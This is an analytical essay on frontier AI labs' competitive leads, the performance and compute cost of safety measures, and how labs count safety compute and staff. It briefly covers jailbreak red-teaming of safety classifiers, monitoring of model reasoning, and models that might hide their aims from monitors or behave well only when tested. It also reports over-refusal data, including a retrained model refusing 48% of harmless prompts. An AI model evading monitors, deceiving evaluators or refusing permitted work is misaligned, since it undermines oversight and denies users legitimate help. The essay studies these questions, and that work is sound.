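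A rival can shorten a lab's lead by copying its model instead of repeating the work. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models for this purpose. Selling access to a lab's best model can therefore help rivals catch up, but a lab that keeps the model to itself gives up that revenue.

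Theft can end a lead even faster, because a rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, immediately has the model itself. Stealing methods saves the rival the time it would have spent discovering them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. A lab can't reliably estimate its losses from theft because it can't count the cases that nobody catches. It can at least ask how many people know the methods behind its lead and how many of them could leave for a rival.

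A single score also hides what each lab is good at. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 led a coding test with 69.9%, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business tasks, Google's model came first with 53.9% and GPT-6 Astra was last of the three with 41.4%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's later claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. AI research is probably the most important field for safety, since a rival that leads only there could soon catch up in the rest.

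The size of a lead can depend on the effort setting at which models are tested. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort, three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. One setting lower, the top models were all tied at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A rival can close some gaps by using more compute on each answer, without building a better model.

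Suppose a lab leads by six points, or about five months. Its rival has an unreleased model two months ahead of its public one, and the lab has no unreleased model ahead of its own. The directors expect copying and leaks to save the rival another month. That leaves a lead of two months, which an error of three points in one of the scores would eliminate. If the directors insist on staying in front, they can't responsibly plan to spend more than a few weeks of it. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next major model by six weeks. At the average pace, the frontier gains 1.6 points in that time.

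### The lead at the moment that matters

All of these figures describe the current lead. The lead that matters for alignment is the one a lab will have when it can build a system dangerous enough to need the extra safety work, and the current lead is a weak guide to it. Anthropic had the top ECI score in July 2024, OpenAI had it in January 2025, July 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic had it again by July 2026. In two of those four six-month periods, the lab that led at the start also led at the end.

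Where a lead comes from affects how long it will last. A lead based on one unpublished technique can end at any time, while one based on chips lasts until the rival can get as many. Anthropic argues that a lead in chips also grows, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods and then AIs that do research themselves. But rivals can use those AIs too once the leader sells access to them. Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their own research.

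AI research assistants also change how much progress a lab makes in a month. Suppose one lab is four months ahead when its AIs become good enough to triple the speed of its research, and its rival gets the same boost on reaching the same point four months later. By then the leader has made 12 months of progress at the old pace. Its lead on the ECI has grown from under 5 points to 14, and anyone who still converted points to time at the old rate of 14 a year would report a one-year lead. But the rival is now three times faster too, so it needs only four months to reach the leader's current level.

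The leader still gains something. If AIs speed up safety research as much as capability research, those four months allow a year's worth of safety work, except for steps that must wait for a person's judgement. The four months also fall close to when Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. On these assumptions, a lab should prefer to use its lead late. But it can't save its lead, and a lab that postpones safety work to stay ahead may have fallen to second place by the critical point and still not have done the work.

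### Whether any lab has a lead at all

OpenAI was in first place 80% of the time, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage over other labs. Its lead is therefore probably more than measurement error, even though first place changes every few weeks and in November 2026 the scores were level again eight days after a record. But if rivals could match OpenAI's best models within weeks, its lead doesn't give it much time to spend on safety.

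A better reply is that public scores don't show how far ahead a lab is in using AI to do its research. A lab might be level with its rivals on released models but far ahead in this respect, and it would then pull away later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In Linford's summary of the finding, evaluators say Anthropic's pace has doubled. If its rivals' pace had not, Anthropic would have a real lead even with the scores tied.

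Outsiders can't check how far ahead a lab is. According to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence because it might help other developers. That is some evidence that Anthropic thinks it has methods its rivals lack, though a company that was unsure whether it had them would also be cautious. METR adds that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to fit the evidence together. METR also examined only one lab, and measuring a lead requires comparing labs.

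Figures from OpenAI and Google provide evidence against rapid automation at those labs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses them to argue that AIs manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AIs complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Slow progress at OpenAI and Google would make an Anthropic lead more likely if Anthropic's research has sped up, but less likely if its AIs struggle with real research in the same way.

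According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model has had only the first, general stage of training. Tracking perplexity could reveal improvements before they reach a product, but comparing labs would require them all to test on the same text and count it in the same way.

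A durable lead in research automation is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that one exists. A director who is told that the lab has one should ask how much longer its last major research project would have taken without AI, and what the lab knows about the same figure for its nearest rival. If nobody can answer the second question, it is safer to assume that the lab has no lead it can use for safety work.

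## Measuring what safety costs in performance, compute and delay

A lab with no lead can still do safety work if the work delays it by only a few days. Researchers have measured parts of this burden, known as the alignment tax, for current models. One common safeguard used to increase the compute needed to run a model by about 24%, and now increases it by about 1%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has lowered its reasoning score by anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds, depending on the method. Nobody knows how far these figures apply to the more capable systems that worry people most.

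### Lost performance, development cost and delay

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads it at Anthropic, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax means the aligned model does some task worse than an unaligned one. A development tax is what the lab spends on alignment, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to align a newly trained model well enough to release it.

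Leike suggests stating lost performance as extra compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute per answer to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A lab that always generates two answers and keeps the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a lab that generates four answers on a tenth of its tasks. But the model would have produced one of those four answers anyway, so the extra compute is 30%.

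His figures for development cost and delay come from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as models get more expensive. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it in three, because it could reuse data and code.

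Performance matters most when no lab is clearly ahead and they sell similar models. Customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax (performance lost to safety measures) might be prohibitive. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. He acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways.

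In a race where the first lab to finish takes nearly everything, delay matters most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models such a race between two countries or companies. The chance that a system is safe after τ months of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the monthly rate at which the research succeeds. If λ is 0.1, the chance is 45% after six months, 70% after a year and 91% after two. A developer that spends a second year on safety research makes its system much safer, but a rival may have won by then, and finishing a month late is almost as bad as finishing a year late. This result assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. So far the competition has looked more like an ordinary market, since first place on Epoch AI's index has changed many times and labs that lost it have often won it back.

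Lost performance matters least when a lab uses AIs to do its own alignment research, because those AIs don't have to win customers. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a lab could probably afford. Leike thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for this research, depending on how much work the AIs had to do. The lab would still have to avoid delay, because the research is of little use if it arrives after the system it was meant to make safe.

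### How much reasoning a model loses when it learns to refuse

The newest measurement looks encouraging. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to consider whether a request is harmful before answering it. The average safety test score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rose from 44 to 93. Its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed, from 65.5 to 64.8. On the same five tests, the average for a model twice that size went from 73.4 to 73.8.

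At each training step, the method calculates a direction of change, s, that would improve the model's safety and another, r, that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with s − (s·r/|r|²)r, which removes the part of the safety change that would undo the reasoning. This protection is exact only for very small steps, so real steps can still do some damage. Without this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 2.5 points lower in mathematics and one point lower in coding. Leaving ordinary reasoning problems out of the training did slightly more harm, so much of the good result comes from training on safety and reasoning together.

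The averages also don't show two losses. On one of the coding tests, the same model fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It also refused far more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original model refused 4.7% of these, while the retrained one refused 48%, or 22% after extra training to reduce the problem. The published safety scores match those of the version that refused 48%, so the good reasoning scores probably belong to that version too. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, because these tests contain only questions chosen to cause them. A board that saw only the average reasoning scores would think that the model had lost less than a point.

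Earlier results were much worse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals. Its rate of harmful answers to harmful questions fell from 60% to under 1%, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. Training on a second set of examples, which reasoned at length before refusing, reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of harmful questions.

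The first round of training took ten minutes on eight chips, so it added almost no development cost or delay, but the loss of performance would have ruined the product. A lab that reported only the compute it used for alignment would have missed nearly all of the alignment tax.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that much of this loss was avoidable. They suspected that models lose reasoning ability when they train on examples written by people or other models in an unfamiliar style. After training on the same short refusals, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.8% to 18.5% on reasoning tests, but only to 48.7% when it first rewrote the examples in its own words. Its safety score was 96.3% with the rewritten examples and 99.5% with the originals. Both sets taught the model the same thing, so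 about three-quarters of the original loss came from the way the examples were written. The remaining nine-point loss is still serious for a lab whose rivals are level with it.

Other methods add safety earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic texts about well-behaved AI to the general text a model first learns from. This had only a marginal effect on general ability and needs no new algorithm, which should make labs more willing to adopt it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the overall evidence doesn't justify assuming that safety must reduce usefulness, and recommends measuring both together.

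The oldest figures are the least relevant to labs today. In 2022, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and question answering, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training text back into the training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later work on training with human feedback found losses in the same skills and in reading comprehension. Averaging the weights of models from before and after the training reduced these losses the most but didn't eliminate them.

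Tests with right and wrong answers can also miss what customers notice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open-weight models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Both versions received harmless questions on sensitive subjects in six languages, and an AI judge picked the more helpful answer. The judge preferred the unrestricted copy more often in most of the other languages than in English. On two of the three sets of questions, the versions refused almost equally often, so refusals couldn't explain most of the difference. The original models answered, but with less practical detail. A lab that counts only refusals will therefore underestimate how much its safety measures reduce performance, especially for customers who don't write in English.

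### The cost of checking every answer

A lab can also leave its model unchanged and use a second system to block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller models trained using written rules to block content such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

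*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version, which works in two stages. A probe reads the main model's internal activity as it writes, and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute and makes the decision. The probe itself needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations that the main model has already made. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The first version checked everything with separate classifiers and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

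Cunningham and colleagues also give a figure of 3.5%, which is a share of the first version's overhead. An auditor could easily mistake it for a share of the compute that serves customers. The first version's overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of 1%.

The lab that uses 60 units of compute to serve customers would need about 14 more units to run the first version, equal to over a third of its research compute. It would need only 0.6 more to run the new one. Anthropic took about a year to get from the first version to the new one, and its paper has 29 authors. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted this development tax to reduce the performance tax, both for itself and for rivals, who can now read how the method works.

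It is less clear how much refusals fell. The first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is 19 conversations. The new version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different traffic and different models. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the drop was only about a third. Either way, refusals are now rare enough that few customers would leave because of them.

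The new version of the safeguard probably works better than the older design. Attackers hired by Anthropic found one serious weakness in the new version in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the old rate they would have found about four, but a single discovery is weak evidence for how much better the new version is. None of the attackers found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

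Labs also want people or other AIs to be able to check a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. To keep that reasoning readable, a lab might have to give up a training method that makes the model better but its reasoning harder to follow. It might also run a smaller model for longer, which would take more compute. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and inconsistent link between how able small models are and how much their reasoning reveals. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, training to follow instructions produced very revealing reasoning but much worse performance. So there is no fixed amount of performance or compute that a lab must give up for readable reasoning, and results from models this small are weak evidence of how much it would have to give up at the frontier.

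### Turning lost compute into months

These percentages are easier to compare with a lead when they are in months. Suppose two labs are equal and their compute grows at the same rate, g, so that each has e^(gd) times as much after d months. If one of them loses a constant share, t, of its compute to safety overhead, it has only 1 − t times as much useful compute as its rival. It reaches the rival's present level when (1 − t)e^(gd) = 1. Solving for d gives the delay:

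d = −ln(1 − t)/g

If compute doubles every six months, g is about 0.116 a month. The delay is twice as long if compute takes twice as long to double.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if compute doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 months (under 3 days) | 0.17 months (about 5 days) |
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 5 months |
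| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |

A safeguard that doubles the compute needed for a task adds 100% overhead, but the share of compute lost is 50%. The delay also depends on where the compute comes from. If the lab in the example ran the first version of Anthropic's classifiers by taking 14 of the 38 units it uses for capability research, it would fall about four months behind. The new version would set it back about four days. If the lab charged its customers more instead, its research would not slow down, but it might lose some customers.

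The formula assumes that the labs differ only in the tax and that capability depends only on the compute each can use at the time. The delay then stays the same however long the tax lasts. A cruder assumption is that each month's progress is proportional to that month's compute. In that case, a lab that loses a quarter of its compute falls another three months behind every year. The formula is probably more accurate when labs quickly pick up each other's methods, and the cruder assumption when they keep their methods secret. Under either assumption, a tax that reduces revenue can leave the lab with less money for chips, so its compute grows more slowly and the gap widens.

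Delays that more chips can't shorten have to be counted separately from compute. If a lab tests a model for two months before release while its researchers keep training the next one, it loses two months of sales but may not fall behind in research. A test that must finish before training can continue sets the lab back much more, because it delays research too. Directors should ask which kind of delay a test causes before they reject it as too slow.

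### Why safety might cost little or nothing

Alignment can also make a model more valuable. A model with only general training continues whatever text it receives, which often isn't what the user wants. In OpenAI's evaluations, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Customers therefore got more from alignment than from a great deal of extra compute. Leike calls this a negative performance tax, although he notes that it leaves out the effect of content restrictions.

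In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, extends this argument to competition between labs. He argues that pressure to release new models has given labs a strong reason to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI that puts another model through long, realistic conversations and tries to get it to deceive, flatter or sabotage. A separate AI scores the result, so labs can test a change in days and keep it if the score improves. By this measure, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially better behaved during 2025 while also becoming more capable.

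Rinehart borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's principle that societies learn what is safe mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier, so a lab that stops because the next step might be dangerous also gives up what it would have learned. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that a lab can notice and correct, but less so for a mistake that nobody survives or a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee that the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

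Some opponents of regulation make the same argument about countries, saying that safety rules would cause the United States to lose to China. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at bills that would make the largest labs publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of the two nonprofits that do similar tests at $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a lab's tests. That is about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People who work at labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in all. He added perhaps another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

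Alexander says the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. A 2% tax would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. By the formula, with compute doubling every six months, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of about 20 months, which is within his range, and the tax would shorten it by five days. Chip exports matter far more than the tax. He cites a calculation that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about two times. A fall from ten times to two would shorten the lead by about 14 months.

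His 1% is an informal guess from people he doesn't name, and it treats delay as time a lab could buy back. He also considers a case with ten rules that each cost ten times as much. Together they would double the cost of training, which amounts to a six-month delay, and he accepts that this could decide a close race. But he thinks safety rules could help the United States, because security that stops an AI from getting out also makes the model harder for spies to steal.

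For a lab level with its American rivals, whether the rules also cover those rivals matters more than the comparison with China. If they do, even a 10% burden leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged. However, Alexander's 1% estimate mostly covers testing and disclosure. A lab can do this testing and disclosure, report honestly that its model is dangerous, and still not know how to make it safe.

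### The cost that nobody has measured

Leike's warning that his figures may not hold for more capable models applies to all these measurements. OpenAI cut its alignment work from nine months to three by reusing methods that he expected to stop working on such models. Those methods depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When people struggle to judge a model's work, raters can reward convincing mistakes, and adding more raters or compute to the same training won't fix the problem. Leike wanted AIs to help people judge such work, but the tools for doing this well were still in development when he wrote.

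The experiments on refusals don't test this, because their examples are requests that a person or a present-day AI can recognise as harmful, and the desired behaviour is to refuse. Anthropic's classifiers protect against a user who wants dangerous information. A model that pursued its own aims would be a different problem, especially if it could learn to hide what it was doing from the probe that reads its internal activity. The 1% overhead for preventing misuse is therefore not an estimate of the overhead for controlling such a model.

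People who expect the tax to stay low can reply that critics could have said the same about each earlier generation, and that the cost of running classifiers fell by more than 95% in about a year. That is a good reason to expect labs to keep making known safeguards cheaper, but it doesn't show that they will find new ones in time. Both sides can accept the low measurements and still disagree about whether labs will find them.

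A board could at least track how the tax changes. For each new model, the lab would report the performance lost, the compute added and the time taken for the same level of safety. If the share of compute lost rose from 1% to 10% and then to 50% over three models, the delay would grow from three days to about a month and then to six months. The directors would have some warning before the delay exceeded any lead the lab might have.

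Even this comparison would be impossible for the first system that present methods can't make safe. If a lab can't build a safe version, or can't tell whether it has built one, it has no known safe version to compare with the unsafe one.

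## Counting the compute, staff and time that labs now give to safety

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, which is probably about 4% of all its compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20%, but the team meant to receive it reportedly never did. Before comparing such numbers, a board should find out what total each percentage is based on, what work the lab counts as safety, what period the figure covers, and whether anyone outside the lab checked it.

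### One week at Anthropic

The 6% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic also measured how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees AI agents. It calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A computing job can leave a record of who ran it and for how long, but nobody can keep a similar record of how much thought a researcher gave to safety.

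The sample week was 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The safety share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic described both figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

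A one-week sample can overstate or understate the share of compute a lab usually gives to safety. Suppose a lab gives safety 4% of its research compute for twelve weeks, then 30% in the thirteenth, when it tests a new model. Its average is 6%, but a one-week sample would show 4% or 30%. A large training run during the sample week would also lower the safety share. Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly, which should eventually show whether the week it measured was typical.

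Anthropic also calculated the 6% figure itself, and outside evaluators have yet to confirm it. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measurements like this one.

News reports changed the figure's meaning within a day. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. That wording omits the restriction to research compute, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. A director who read only that report might think safety gets as much as 12% of all compute, about three times the likely figure. EconoTimes took the 12% to be the share of all research compute used for AI-driven research. Soni's reading is probably right, since Business Today's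 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* agree with it.

### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic's Form S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public, provides the figures to convert the 6% into a share of all compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. Serving paying customers accounted for at most $2.38 billion, or 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. If 6% of that went to safety, safety received 4% of all compute.

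This is a rough ceiling. The 66% includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, and if that use made up a tenth of the 66%, safety's share would fall to 3.6%. But the amounts for customers and free access are maximums, so research may have used more than 66%, which would raise safety's share. The calculation also applies figures from one week in July to spending from January to June, and assumes every dollar buys the same amount of chip time. The only firm ceiling for that week is 6%, which would be safety's share if research used all of the compute.

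If the July week was typical, Anthropic used about $360 million of compute on safety research in six months, or $2 million a day. A year earlier, training, research and internal use made up at least $1.20 billion of the $2.33 billion spent on all compute. The same 6% of that $1.20 billion would have been about $70 million, or 3% of all compute. So a lab can report a fivefold rise in safety spending, and a higher share of all compute going to safety, without changing how it divides its research compute.

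The lab in the example uses 60 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers. On the same scale, Anthropic would use about 27 for paying customers, 7 for free access, 4 for safety and 62 for everything else. If we count all 62 as capability research, moving ten of them to safety would cut that research by about 16%, compared with 26% in the example. A lab that uses most of its compute for research can therefore raise its safety share with a smaller percentage loss of speed.

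The filing doesn't commit Anthropic to any share, though. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, but it says that customers want more compute than it has. Managers can move compute from such a pool to safety and take it back just as easily, and paying customers would otherwise use whatever compute stays with safety.

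The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, in a draft filing that Reuters reviewed, didn't disclose its spending on safety research and told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz read the published version and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, so its tone is weak evidence of what it will spend. A safety budget that investors could check would be much better evidence.

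### What OpenAI's spending reveals

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute to run models for users. Research and development therefore took 73% of the total, close to Anthropic's share two years later. The $5 billion combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research, and the $2 billion figure depends on Epoch's assumption that OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over two years.

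The estimate relies on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of that year. It also leaves out Microsoft's spending to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so more than 27% of the compute behind those models went to users. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2025 at about $9 billion.

None of these totals separates safety from capability. If OpenAI had given safety 6% of its research compute in 2024, that would have been about $300 million, while 1% would have been $50 million. Either amount fits the breakdown, so a board couldn't work out what a lab spends on safety even from a good estimate of its research budget.

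Counting only final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, would miss most of a lab's research and development compute. Epoch AI finds that these runs account for a small fraction of the total. The fraction was about 12% at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%, and it was similar at OpenAI. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which are the hardest compute to classify because safety and capability experiments can look alike.

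Safety's share of total compute would mean little for Google and Meta, because much of their compute runs search, video and advertising. Its share of research compute is a better basis for comparing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as the labs all define AI research the same way.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to research how to align superintelligence, and promised that work 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. A fifth of all its compute would have been about 27% of its research compute on Epoch's split for 2024, over four times Anthropic's share in the July week.

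But the promise was about compute secured by a certain date, and OpenAI was going to buy much more. Suppose a lab makes such a promise when it has 100 units of compute a year, and its compute then doubles every year, reaching 800 by the fourth year. The promise could mean 20 units in total or 20 units each year. It could also mean a fifth of whatever the lab has at the time, although the words "to date" make that reading less likely.

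| What the lab gives to safety | Total over four years | Share of compute in year four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 20 units | 0.6% |
| 20 units each year | 80 units | 2.5% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 300 units | 20% |

A lab could keep the first version of the promise and still give safety a smaller share in the fourth year than most readers of the headline would expect.

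OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024. The remaining members moved to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Later that month, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were on one side of a dispute, but Leike's public statement supports their account.

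On 1 August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the promise in a post, which Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces. He said OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but he had changed the terms. The compute no longer had to go to superintelligence alignment, so OpenAI could count filters for current products or tests it already ran. He also left out "secured to date" and the four years. Read literally, the new wording promises more compute, since 20% of current compute grows as the company does.

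The article then described the commitment as "up to 20%", which turns a minimum into a maximum, so a lab that gave 1% to safety would satisfy that wording.

An auditor could ask OpenAI how much compute it has used each year since 2023 for superintelligence alignment, and how much for all safety work. The auditor could then compare each figure with 20% of OpenAI's total compute for that year and with 20% of the compute it had in July 2023. The four results would probably differ widely, and OpenAI would have to explain which measure it had promised to meet.

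### People and testing time

Anthropic has warned, according to Business Today, that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise. In a model of how a lab divides its compute, Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety, at its usual level of spending, needs no dedicated compute. Some of that half might come from studying models already in use. If the assumed share is even roughly right, doubling safety compute would yield much less than twice the safety knowledge.

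As with compute, the share of staff working on safety depends on which total is used. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, including people who sell Claude, negotiate chip contracts and do the accounts. To use invented numbers, if 300 employees worked on safety and Anthropic had 2,000 researchers, the safety staff would be under 6% of all employees but 15% of the researchers. A lab could truthfully quote either percentage.

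Safety headcounts also depend on which jobs a lab includes. A lab may use "safety" for people who ban abusive accounts, for security engineers who protect model weights, and for researchers who study whether a model is hiding its aims. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He counted only people working on long-term risks. OpenAI could truthfully have given a much larger number at the time by including the other two groups. His figures are now too old to describe OpenAI's staffing, but a fall of nearly half in a few months is a reason to ask for headcounts every quarter.

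Headcounts also cover a shrinking part of the labour. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, nearly six for every employee. Safety accounts for 12% of AI-driven research but only 6% of research compute, which might mean that it gets more of this new labour than its share of compute suggests. Another explanation is that big training runs, which mostly count as capability work, use a lot of compute but few agents. Anthropic could settle this by publishing agent hours for safety and capability research separately.

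Testing time is easier to state than staff numbers, but just as easy to misread. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its most powerful models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation can shorten a fixed set of tests without making them worse, but it is less able to replace the weeks skilled people spend looking for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

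Testing an early version for four weeks may reveal little about a model that the lab keeps training afterwards. A director who hears that a model had four weeks of testing should therefore ask which version the testers had and whether they could have stopped the release.

Labs are under commercial pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 partly because using more would have taken longer at a time of strong market pressure. A lab willing to shorten training for the sake of an earlier release will also be tempted to shorten safety tests, since these can delay the product but don't improve it.

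Outside funding doesn't change the totals much. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research outside the labs. That is about ten days of Anthropic's safety compute at the rate estimated above. The comparison somewhat understates the fund's value, because the money can pay for mathematicians and others who need few chips, and no lab can move it to a product launch.

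### Work that is both safety and capability research

Any lab can raise its safety share by changing what it counts as safety. Suppose the lab in the example uses 2 of its 40 units of research compute for work that helps only safety, 1 for work that mainly helps safety but also makes models somewhat more capable, 3 for work that helps safety and capabilities equally, and 34 for ordinary capability research.

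Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would count anything with a positive effect on capability as capability work, so the lab's safety share would be 2 out of 40, or 5%. Anthropic counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability research. If Anthropic counts work that mainly helps safety as safety, the same lab would report 3 out of 40, or 7.5%, under its rule. If the lab counted everything useful for safety, it would report 6 out of 40, or 15%, which is three times the first figure for the same use of compute.

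A lab needn't be dishonest to count work as safety research when it also improves a product. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT was both alignment research and product development. Researchers who study why a model gives wrong answers may make it both safer and better. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can advance capability, which makes the two hard to tell apart even when an auditor can see exactly how a lab uses its chips.

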